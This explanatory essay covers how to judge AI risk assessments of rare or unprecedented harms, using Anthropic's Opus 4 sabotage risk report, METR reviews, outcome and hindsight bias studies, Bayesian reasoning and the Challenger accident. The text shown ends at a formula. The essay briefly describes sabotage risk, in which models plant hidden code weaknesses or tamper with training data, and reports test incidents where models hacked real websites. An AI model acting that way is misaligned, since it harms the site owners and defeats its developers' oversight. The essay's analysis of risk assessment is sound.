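# Judging AI risk assessments fairly when the events in question happen once or never

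## What is being judged when a rare event is assessed

A risk assessment is a judgment, stated in numbers or words, of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, with reasons. Insurers and weather services have long made such judgments and can usually check them, because house fires and rain are frequent enough to compare with the predictions. AI companies, regulators and forecasters now publish assessments of harms that have happened rarely or never, such as an AI system sabotaging the company that runs it, or human extinction. People who later judge those assessments usually compare the predictions with what happened. When events are few, this comparison provides little information, and knowing the outcome also distorts people's judgment of the assessment.

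In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a risk report, a document in which a company argues how large the catastrophic risk from its models is. The report mainly covered Claude Opus 4, along with the closely related Opus 4.1. Anthropic (2025) rated the "sabotage risk" from these models as "very low, but not completely negligible". Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model, acting on its own, takes misaligned actions (roughly, actions toward ends its developers would reject) that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's main reasons were that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, was poor at covering its tracks, and seemed to have no stable dangerous goals. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was low (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk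 Report*, 2025). Anthropic retired Opus 4 from its own platforms in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and no catastrophe has followed.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk was very low. If the chance of contributing to one had been one in fifty, which few people would call very low, no catastrophe would still have been the most likely outcome. A catastrophe would not have conclusively proved Anthropic wrong either, since risks that are "not completely negligible" sometimes come true. Critics who call such an assessment right or wrong may be judging different things: the probability Anthropic stated, the decision someone based on it, or the process that produced both.

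### The probability, the decision and the process

Anyone who wants to judge the probability must first know what it was. Anthropic called the risk "very low" without giving a number, and its staff wrote that they understood the routes to harm too poorly to agree on a precise estimate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does define its terms numerically, using "extremely likely" for a probability of at least 95% and "likely" for at least 66%, according to the statistician Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2018). Without such a scale, "very low" can cover different levels of risk. In a later document, Anthropic rated a newer model's risk as "very low, but higher than for" earlier models, so the phrase now covers at least two levels.

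The decision has to be judged separately from the probability, because it also depends on the stakes and the alternatives. A factory owner can correctly put the chance of a deadly explosion at one in a thousand and still decide badly by accepting that risk to save a week's work. An inaccurate probability can also be harmless, since a walker who hears "60% chance of rain" when 90% would have been right takes an umbrella either way. In the Opus 4 case, it is not obvious which decision should be judged. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* when the model was already in use, and they describe the exercise as practice for obligations that might come later. They called it a "risk report" because they were not arguing that the risk lay below a level fixed in advance. The stated risk, "very low", is therefore not enough by itself to determine whether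 it was acceptable to go on selling the model.

A developer may rate a model's risks as low and still not release it. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic still rated the most serious risks from its models as low but did not plan to release its internal "Model 2". A developer might hold a model back because the model is dangerous, or because it was built for internal work.

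Process-based evaluation judges an assessment by the evidence the assessors gathered, the reasoning they applied to it and the checks they allowed others to make, not by the later outcome. Its verdict can differ from a judgment of the conclusion. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4 but objected that the claim that the model could not hide its reasoning was imprecise about which tasks it covered. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was harsher about a different Anthropic document, from February 2026, and said the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. An unsupported conclusion may still be true, but readers have little reason to believe it.

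### Luck and the quality of a decision

The process can be good or bad, and so can the result, which gives four combinations. In the table below, the examples in each row share one process, so their results differ only by luck. The upper row is invented. The lower row uses figures from *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report.

| | No harm followed | Harm followed |
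|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | A surgeon with good data tells a patient that an operation carries a 1% risk of death. The patient has strong reasons to accept the risk, agrees and recovers. | Another patient with the same odds and the same reasons agrees and dies. |
| **Unsound process** | Anthropic runs a test in which its models have internet access that nobody intended. On nearly all of 141,006 occasions, no break-in follows. | In three incidents during the same test, models hack real websites. |

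The statisticians' magazine Amstat News (2026) calls a good decision with a bad outcome a "bad beat" and a bad decision with a good outcome "dumb luck". People who judge by results misjudge both. They blame a surgeon who made a sound decision but whose patient died, and they see no problem with an unwise test that happened to break nothing.

Psychologists call this mistake outcome bias, which means rating a decision better or worse because of how it turned out, when the outcome adds nothing relevant to what is known about the decision. Baron and Hershey studied it with medical decisions and gambles in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Someone who has read the surgeon's data learns nothing about the quality of the advice from one death. But judging by outcomes is not biased when they add relevant information, so a person who knows only that patients at a certain hospital keep dying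 has good reason to ask how the hospital works.

Hindsight bias is the related error of believing, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. It leads a critic to misjudge what the assessor could have foreseen. Outcome bias can mislead even a critic who knows exactly what the assessor knew.

Dumb luck is the harder of the two mismatches to find, because nobody has a reason to investigate a year in which nothing goes wrong. Even the break-ins in the Anthropic test, thezvi points out, were noticed by the company only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at another developer, OpenAI. But facts about process can come to light without any harm. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported an 11-month gap in one of the company's safeguards. The length of the gap and the number of exchanges that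 passed through it count against the process whether or not anyone misused the gap.

Public arguments about warnings mostly use two other terms, miss and false alarm. A miss is a harm that nobody warned of, and a false alarm is a warning that no harm followed. Both terms describe how a warning matched an outcome, which doesn't settle whether the warning was reasonable. Someone who correctly gives a 10% chance of disaster on many separate occasions will raise a "false alarm" about nine times out of ten.

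### Events that recur, happen once or have never happened

How much we can learn from an outcome depends on the kind of event. Security incidents are rare for any one system, but they recur, so their frequency can be measured. Three incidents in 141,006 occasions of unintended access is a rate of about one in 47,000. With enough such counts, a critic can check an assessor's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the assessor is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability happen. A critic can also apply a scoring rule, a formula that scores a stated probability against the actual outcome.

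Counts of this sort include only the incidents that somebody noticed, and they reflect the models and safeguards in use at the time. They also measure small events rather than large ones. A website break-in during a test is not a catastrophe, and it may not even be a near miss, an event in which only chance or a last remaining safeguard prevented serious harm. Such incidents can still change an assessment. In 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the greater uncertainty that followed its disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

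A particular model is released only once, so its release supplies a single outcome. The value of that outcome as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the outcome would be if the risk were low than if it were high. For a few weeks without major incidents, the ratio is usually close to one, though not necessarily exactly one, because a safe model and a moderately dangerous one would both most often get through those weeks without any. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, says the evaluators would have been less confident had the model not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic had left most evidence of this type out of its earlier Opus 4 report because it wanted an argument that it could carry over to later models.

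Questions about one-off events can also be hard to resolve. A forecasting question resolves when its answer is known and people can score the forecasts. "Will Opus 4 contribute to a catastrophe?" has not quite reached that point. Anthropic examined several routes to harm, including hidden weaknesses planted in computer code and tampering with the training data of future models. Either kind of damage could surface long after the model's retirement. Each further year without visible damage makes this less likely, but there is no date after which it can be ruled out.

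Human extinction has never happened, so there is no past case to learn from, but people still estimate its probability. In September 2026, CBS News reported one such estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Humanity's survival so far does little to test a forecast like this, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million has no better record of extinctions and non-extinctions to point to than a pessimist who puts it at one in ten. Both forecasts have to be judged on indirect evidence: the arguments, the smaller events that should come first if the arguments are right, and the forecasters' results on other questions.

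A single assessment can involve events that happen once, events that have never happened, and events that happen repeatedly. Anthropic's judgment on Opus 4 concerned one model's period of use, which will not repeat. The harm it considered was a catastrophe of a kind nobody has seen, but much of the evidence came from small failures that testers could count.

### What a probability for a single event means

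An older dispute underlies the disputes over evidence. It concerns what "a 10% chance" means when the event can happen only once. On the frequency reading, a probability describes a group of cases. A 30% chance of rain tomorrow means that rain follows three out of ten days with weather like today's. On the other reading, a probability is the degree of belief of a person with certain information. Dawid gives the standard way to define it, as the odds at which that person would be willing to bet.

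The frequency reading depends on a reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar enough to supply a frequency for a new one. There is often more than one candidate. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics examination. His risk of failing could be the share of his other examinations that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both figures are reasonable, but they will usually differ. Similarly, one class for Opus 4 would be Anthropic's earlier models, and another would be all AI systems that do unsupervised work inside companies.

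Some events have no obvious reference class. After the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Barack Obama described the intelligence that bin Laden was in the house as "a 55/45 situation". There was no series of similar houses from which to calculate a frequency, so the number makes most sense as a degree of belief. Finding bin Laden there did not confirm that number, because the discovery fitted an estimate of 90% better and was also compatible with one of 30%.

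The two readings imply different kinds of error. If a probability is a frequency, an assessor can get the rate wrong or choose a poor reference class, and one outcome can hardly reveal either mistake. A strict follower of this view would have to call any figure for human extinction meaningless, even a reassuring one. If a probability is a degree of belief, there is no true number to miss, and two people with different information can give different answers without either being at fault. They can still go wrong by ignoring what they knew, holding probabilities that contradict one another, or being badly calibrated over many statements. A critic who takes this view therefore has to examine the process or a long record rather than the single outcome.

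The readings agree in some cases. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a person who thinks the order of a series of cases doesn't matter must expect their frequency to settle at some value, and on learning that value should use it as the probability for each case. This holds only while the person cannot tell the cases apart. Once a teacher learns that Karl is unusually bright, the class's failure rate is no longer the right probability that Karl will fail. New AI models raise the same difficulty because developers change them on purpose. METR judged that the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were plausibly large enough that the older model's good behavior could not give strong assurance about the newer one.

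## How knowing the outcome changes the verdict: the experiments

In their 1988 experiments, Baron and Hershey told participants the outcome of a decision and everything the decision-maker had known, including the probability of each result. This was meant to rule out a reasonable defence of judging decisions by their results, which is that a result may reveal what the decision-maker knew. If a patient dies, for example, perhaps the surgeon knew that the patient was frail and operated anyway. Because participants already had all the decision-maker's information, the outcome could not reveal any more of it.

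### Decisions with stated odds

In one of the cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and chest pain has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Baron and Hershey chose 8% after pilot tests because it made the choice look difficult. The man's physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated that decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). They rated it once in a version where the operation succeeded and once in a version where the man died, with instructions to rate the quality of the thinking. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

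Across seven pairs of medical cases that differed only in the result, the students rated successes 0.70 points higher on average. They rated the success higher in 44% of pairs, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest, often because they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Real medical decisions are rarely this simple, and students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they had been told. So Baron and Hershey repeated the test with gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision to gamble received an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

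Even the result of the option he didn't take affected the ratings. When the man took the certain $200, participants rated his choice 15.1 on average if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. A company that holds back an AI model is in a similar position. If a competitor releases a comparable model and nothing goes wrong, observers may think less of the company's caution, whatever the odds were when it chose.

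Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight said that outcomes had not influenced them, yet all four had rated successful decisions higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

A later experiment tested this on a larger group, the 29 participants who said that outcomes should not affect their ratings of a decision. They still showed a small bias, 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. Participants also predicted how competent each physician would be in future, imagining that patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. Someone else always performed the procedure, so the physician's surgical skill could not explain a death. Predicted competence was still about three points lower out of 100 after a bad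 outcome, even among people who thought the outcome irrelevant to the prediction.

In the last experiment, the better decision had the worse outcome. Members of Baron's class on decision-making imagined that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. If the student draws from the mystery deck first, switching to the ordinary deck is sensible after losing with a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few reds, but a mistake after winning with a red one. Yet when the student switched and won both times, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. When the student switched and lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

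Baron and Hershey offer several explanations. Judging by results is a useful rule when little else is known, and people may keep applying it where it no longer helps. A death also draws attention to the arguments against operating. In a test of this idea, people gave more weight to the arguments for a physician's decision after a success, but this pattern did not appear when patients made the decision, so attention explains only part of the bias. Some people also seem to treat luck as a personal trait. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

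### The 2023 replication

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, and its hypotheses and analysis were registered in advance. Each person saw only one version, as someone judging a real decision would, and had to answer questions about the odds, the decision-maker and the result before giving a rating.

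| Who decided on the heart operation | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician, 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Patient, 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Physician, 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient, 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The 2023 gaps were 1.10 standard deviations for physicians and 0.77 for patients, which are large effects by the usual conventions in psychology. A standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. But both gaps come from one medical scenario, and other decisions might produce smaller ones.

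Most participants thought that outcomes should count. When asked after their rating whether they should take the outcome into account, participants gave an average answer above 4 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Some may have been using "good decision" in the everyday sense of a decision that worked out, in which case their ratings conflict with decision theory but not with their own standard. The evidence that people break a standard they accept comes from the 44 who said that outcomes should not count. Their average rating was 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. Because the group was so small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08 standard deviations.

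Aiyer and colleagues also point out that neither they nor Baron and Hershey included a group who learned no outcome at all. The experiments therefore can't separate the penalty for failure from the bonus for success. This matters for AI, where the usual outcome so far has been no catastrophe. If most of the effect is a penalty for failure, an uneventful year does little to improve an assessor's reputation, but if much of it is a bonus for success, careless assessors are already getting undeserved credit.

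### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias, unlike outcome bias, changes what the judge believes the odds were. The founding experiments date from 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper describing them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

Fischhoff had students read a short account of an obscure event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and give a probability for each of four possible endings. Some students read no ending. Others read that one of the four had happened, which was false for most of them. In one group of students, those who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. In all of them, students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than those who had read none, by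 an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Nobody knows the true probability that the British would win. Fischhoff notes that no one can disprove a claim that there was a 7% chance of nuclear war in the 1960s, and that the only estimate we can rule out is 100%. The experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each group is told about the ending. Because the groups differ only in what they were told, they should give the same answers about what was foreseeable, but their answers differed.

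Fischhoff then told a new set of students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still put the probability of the reported ending 9.2 points higher than students who really had not known it. When students guessed how other, uninformed students had answered, the difference was 8.7 points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory gave much more weight to the line that British officers had learned caution after "sharp reverses" than those who read of a Gurkha victory. Someone who rereads a risk assessment after a disaster may likewise be struck by a warning that did not stand out to anyone at the time.

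Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth had people estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months after the visits, the same people tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

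Replications of the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no difference among 431 Brazilians who were trying to ignore the ending, and an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. The other failure may not be independent of this one, since its summary describes the result in almost the same words. All three replications used short stories about unfamiliar events. Many studies using other methods have found hindsight bias, including among surgeons and voters, so the main doubt is how large the effect is in this type of test.

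### Professionals and jurors

Experts might do better because they know how often good work ends badly, and three anaesthesia researchers had a practical reason to check. One of them, Cheney, helped lead a long-running study of malpractice claims that relied on outside reviewers to identify substandard care, according to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

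Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists whether the care had been appropriate. According to a US government summary of the study, the anaesthetists were about 30% more likely to call the same care substandard when the injury was severe. The case files gave no probabilities, and a reviewer could reasonably have taken a severe injury as a hint of a lapse the file left out, so bias may not explain the whole difference.

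van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found a similar pattern among 62 Dutch doctors who supervise trainees. In each story a trainee settled on one diagnosis and failed to consider another. A patient with shortness of breath, for example, got antibiotics for pneumonia, and nobody checked for a blood clot in the lung. Sometimes the patient recovered, and sometimes the clot was real. The supervisors' average mark was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average trainee passed or failed on luck.

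The supervisors also wrote comments, and about 97% of their points concerned the trainee's process rather than the result. They made more negative points when the patient had done badly, but someone who read only the comments would think they had judged the reasoning on its merits. Outcome bias can therefore affect process-based evaluation too, because a reviewer who knows that something went wrong can look harder for flaws in the process and will usually find some.

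Knowing about safety investigation reduces the effect of the outcome on people's judgments, though perhaps not by much. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people three invented hospital incidents with an investigation's findings, and varied whether the patient came to little harm, suffered severe harm or died. After a death, people held staff somewhat more responsible than after little or no harm (3.25 against 2.99 on a five-point scale) and thought it more important to investigate (4.73 against 4.09). This fits the observation that bad processes often go unexamined when they happen to do no damage.

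Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise in patient safety weakens these effects but doesn't remove them. Their figures on punishment suggest that the experts were less punitive overall but about as easily swayed by the outcome. Six of the 41 experts recommended a punitive measure when there was little or no harm, and ten did after a death. Among 100 members of the public, the number rose from 25 to 34. The increase was about ten percentage points for the experts and nine for the public, though the expert group is very small.

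The flood experiment in Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) is closer to a dispute about AI risk, because participants had to estimate the probability from conflicting evidence. They considered a city with a new drawbridge, where the river could flood if ice or loose boats jammed under the bridge in winter. A winter operator could prevent this by raising the bridge, at a cost of $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The precaution was therefore worth paying for if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

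Seventy-six Stanford students listened to about half an hour of testimony. A meteorologist said the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. A dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector said it had happened four or five times in 40 years, but could not recall the particular occasions.

Some of the students heard this testimony as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. Others heard nearly the same testimony as jurors, after the city had decided against hiring and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told the jurors to consider only what the city could have known at the time. Six of the 25 planners (24%) thought the operator was worth hiring, while 57% of the jurors thought the city should have hired the operator.

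The jurors also gave higher probabilities, but Kamin and Rachlinski interpret them cautiously. Many answers were just above or below the 10% threshold, with 5% and 15% especially common, so people may have decided first whether the city was to blame and then picked a number to match. A trial also encourages people to assign blame, unlike a planning meeting, so hindsight may not account for the whole difference. The experiment also doesn't establish that the planners were right. Kamin and Rachlinski allow for a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. If this bias exists, jurors may see some risks more accurately than planners do and still be unfair to a planner who judged as well as anyone could at the time.

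### What reduces the effect

Warning people about hindsight bias does not work, or works too weakly to detect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's paper. In the flood experiment, for example, the judge told about half of the jurors that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of ways events might have gone differently. Of these jurors, 56% found against the city, compared with 58% of those who heard no such advice. In earlier studies that Kamin and Rachlinski review, neither urging people to try harder nor paying them for unbiased answers helped.

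Making people do something specific seems to work better. In the studies that reduced hindsight bias, participants had to state reasons why other outcomes could have occurred, or list the facts that supported each one. Even these exercises left some bias. The flood jurors only had to imagine alternatives, which may be why the advice failed. General reflection after the fact didn't help the Dutch supervisors, who gave each trainee practically the same marks after writing their comments as before. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others that reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for ratings.

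Comparing cases that differ only in their outcome probably also reduces the bias. People who notice that they are rating the same decision twice have a reason to be consistent, and nearly half of the paired ratings in Baron and Hershey's first experiment were identical. The gaps for the heart operation were larger in the 2023 study, where each person saw only one version. But the two studies also differed in who took part and how, and the students in 1988 saw the paired cases far apart. Comparison did not remove the bias, since the average gap was still 0.70 among people who had seen both versions.

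The surest remedy is to have people write down their rating of the decision before they can learn the outcome. None of these studies tested this by asking the same people for a rating before and after, but it hardly needs a test, because an outcome cannot influence a rating that is already written down. The written record is necessary because the people who made predictions about Nixon's trips could not recall their own numbers accurately.

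Two legal scholars, Wexler and Schopp, proposed in 1989 that jurors decide whether a defendant was negligent before hearing what happened. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only complete cure for hindsight bias, but jurors can guess from the fact of a trial that an accident occurred. Judging before the outcome is known is much easier with AI risk assessments, because reviewers can publish before then. METR's 2025 review of the Opus 4 report is a fixed record of what informed critics thought of Anthropic's reasoning before the model's retirement.

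### From stated odds to disputed ones

Participants in the surgery and gambling experiments usually knew the exact odds, but assessors of AI risk have no agreed odds to use. Baron and Hershey tested a mild form of disagreement in some versions of the surgery cases, where the death rate was 12% in one hospital study and 4% in another, with no reason to trust either more. The outcome bias was about the same size as when participants were given a single rate of 8%. This is some evidence that the effect doesn't depend on exact odds. But only 29 people took part, and the two hospital rates differed only by a factor of three, while forecasts of an AI catastrophe can differ by far more.

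Wider disagreement among experts probably makes hindsight bias worse in one respect. A judge who has read that a patient's risk was 8% cannot easily believe it was 30%, even knowing that the patient died. If the experts gave several figures or, like Anthropic with "very low", no figure, the judge's estimate can shift more freely with the outcome. Critics could sincerely remember the evidence as having pointed to a catastrophe all along if one happens, or remember the fears as baseless if it never does.

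The critics' defence from the start of this section is partly true again when the odds are disputed. If nobody knows how likely a harm is, its occurrence is evidence about the risk, and people should revise their view of how dangerous the technology was. Their opinion of the assessor may then fall for both good and bad reasons. The experiments give reason to expect that it will fall too far, but they don't show by how much.

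The participants also had little at stake. The students in Philadelphia had no history with the heart surgeon, whereas many people who will judge an AI company's assessment have argued for years that the company is reckless, or that its critics are alarmists. These studies did not measure how knowing the outcome affects the judgment of someone who was hoping to be proved right.

Fischhoff's method could measure the bias in AI cases directly because it doesn't require knowing the true probability. A researcher could give reviewers the same risk report with different endings. Some copies would have an added sentence saying that the model later caused serious damage, others would have one saying that it was retired without incident, and the rest would have no ending. The copies with no ending would provide the baseline that the surgery experiments lacked.

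## What one outcome shows about the assessment behind it

Unlike the participants in the surgery experiments, people who judge real decisions usually know less than the decision-maker did. Baron and Hershey sort the relevant facts by who has them. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knew at the time. Judge information is what only the evaluator knows afterwards, and it normally includes the outcome. Joint information is what both know.

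An outcome can be legitimate evidence about information that only the decision-maker had. Baron and Hershey give the example of a space shuttle accident. Someone who knows only that it happened can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. They think this inference is most useful when the decision-maker has a lot of private information and a motive to mislead evaluators about it. An AI company that reports on its own product may meet both conditions. The more of its internal evidence it shows to outside reviewers such as METR, the less they can learn from a later accident about what the company knew.

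Outcomes can also be evidence about the odds in similar cases, as the first draw from the mystery deck was in Baron and Hershey's card experiment. An operation with a long record and an 8% death rate is more like the ordinary deck, while a newly trained AI model is closer to the mystery deck. What people learn from an outcome should change the next estimate, but it isn't by itself a reason to criticize whoever made the first one.

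Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when it is justified to judge a decision by its outcome, and criticised earlier research for not establishing that doing so is a bias at all. A reply with the same main title, *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), objected that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of a known fallacy, affirming the consequent. An ordinary example of the fallacy is to reason that if it rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it rained. A probabilistic version would be to reason that careless decisions lead to harm more often than careful ones, and harm followed, so the decision was probably careless. Those premises support only the weaker conclusion that the decision is more likely to have been careless than we thought before. How much more likely depends on how often each kind of decision leads to harm and how likely carelessness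 seemed beforehand.

### How far one outcome moves the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its simplest form it says:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a company puts the chance that its product will cause a serious accident in a given year at 1 in 1,000, and a critic puts it at 1 in 20. A reader who has no idea which of them is right starts at even odds. A year without an accident would have a probability of 99.9% on the company's figure and 95% on the critic's. The ratio is about 1.05 in the company's favour, so if the year passes without an accident, the probability that the critic is right falls from 50% to about 49%. An accident would have a probability of 0.1% on the company's figure and 5% on the critic's. The ratio is 50 in the critic's favour, so if there is an accident, the probability that the critic is right rises from 50% to about 98%.

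Each further quiet year multiplies the odds in the company's favor by 1.05. It takes 14 such years before the reader thinks the company is twice as likely to be right as the critic, and about 60 before the odds reach 20 to 1. Even then, an accident in the following year would raise the probability that the critic is right from 5% to 71%. The calculation assumes that the years are independent and the risk stays the same. A company that releases a different AI model every few months may never accumulate 60 comparable trials.

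This lopsidedness is fair to the company. Before the first year begins, the reader should put the probability of an accident at about 2.5%, the average of the two figures. The small chance of moving 48 percentage points toward the critic exactly balances the large chance of moving about one point toward the company. So when the odds are in dispute, people may be reasoning correctly if they think much less of an assessor after a disaster but only slightly better of one after a quiet year.

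The accident is only limited evidence for the critic's estimate. A reader who gave the critic a 1% chance of being right beforehand would still give only 34% afterwards. The accident also supports higher estimates more strongly, favouring an estimate of 1 in 2 ten times as much as the critic's 1 in 20. Someone who predicts disaster at even odds every time will therefore look perceptive after any single disaster, and only a longer series of forecasts can expose the habit.

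### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost the shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986, on the program's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman examined the program's risk estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. Estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and crew had ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, Feynman pointed out, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

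The table compares these two estimates with a third estimate of about 1 in 10, which NASA made decades later. It assumes the risk was the same on every flight.

| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of 24 safe flights and then a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% | 0.79% |
| 1 in 10 (later recalculation, rounded) | 8% | 0.80% |

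The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were poor evidence for the managers' figure. A reader who started at even odds between the managers and the engineers would have moved only to 56% in the managers' favour. The loss then shifted the odds by a factor of 1,000, to nearly 800 to 1 for the engineers. Jones records in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the shuttle had flown 133 successful missions and two fatal ones by the end of the program in 2011. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about 39% on the engineers' figure and about one in a million on the managers'.

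The engineers' estimate may not have been very good either. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flying to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been, and put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on the first flight at 1 in 12. An account of the study on the space-history site collectSPACE gives slightly different figures, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights, and it was lucky to lose only one.

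The last column of the table shows why *Challenger* could not settle this second disagreement. The record through the accident was almost exactly as likely if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 as if it was 1 in 10. The 1 in 10 figure came from studying how the shuttle's parts could fail, which a count of flights does not show. *Challenger* was strong evidence that the engineers were closer to the truth than the managers, but on NASA's later figures the engineers were also wrong, by a factor of about ten.

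NASA kept changing the shuttle, so the final record of 2 in 135 does not measure one fixed risk either. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it dropped substantially only after the accidents had exposed them. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) report in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%, but a later change in how NASA applied foam to the fuel tank raised it by about 80%. Orr (2015) notes in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* that the risk stood at 1 in 90 by one of the last flights.

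The best criticism of the managers doesn't depend on the accident. A range safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that destroyed *Challenger*, and counted 121 failures, or about 4%. Feynman thought better parts and inspection might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not down to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Their statement dates from February 1985, so a reviewer could have made the same objection almost a year before the launch.

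Jones describes a similar episode. An early study for NASA found that booster rockets had failed about once in 40 launches, but assumed a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 based on "engineering judgment". The Air Force complained that the assumed rate had no quantitative justification.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the *Challenger* decision with present choices about AI, argues that the evidence in the two cases differs only in degree. It points out that the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials, and that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested expert judgments. This is a fair defence of acting on rough estimates, but it understates what NASA had, which was a count of 2,900 earlier cases. Nobody has such a count for an AI catastrophe, so critics of an AI company's estimate will seldom be able to point to a frequency that the company ignored,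 and will have to find fault with the company's argument instead.

### When the argument is likelier to fail than the event is to happen

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers shouldn't simply adopt that number, because it is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the chance that readers actually want is:

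P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

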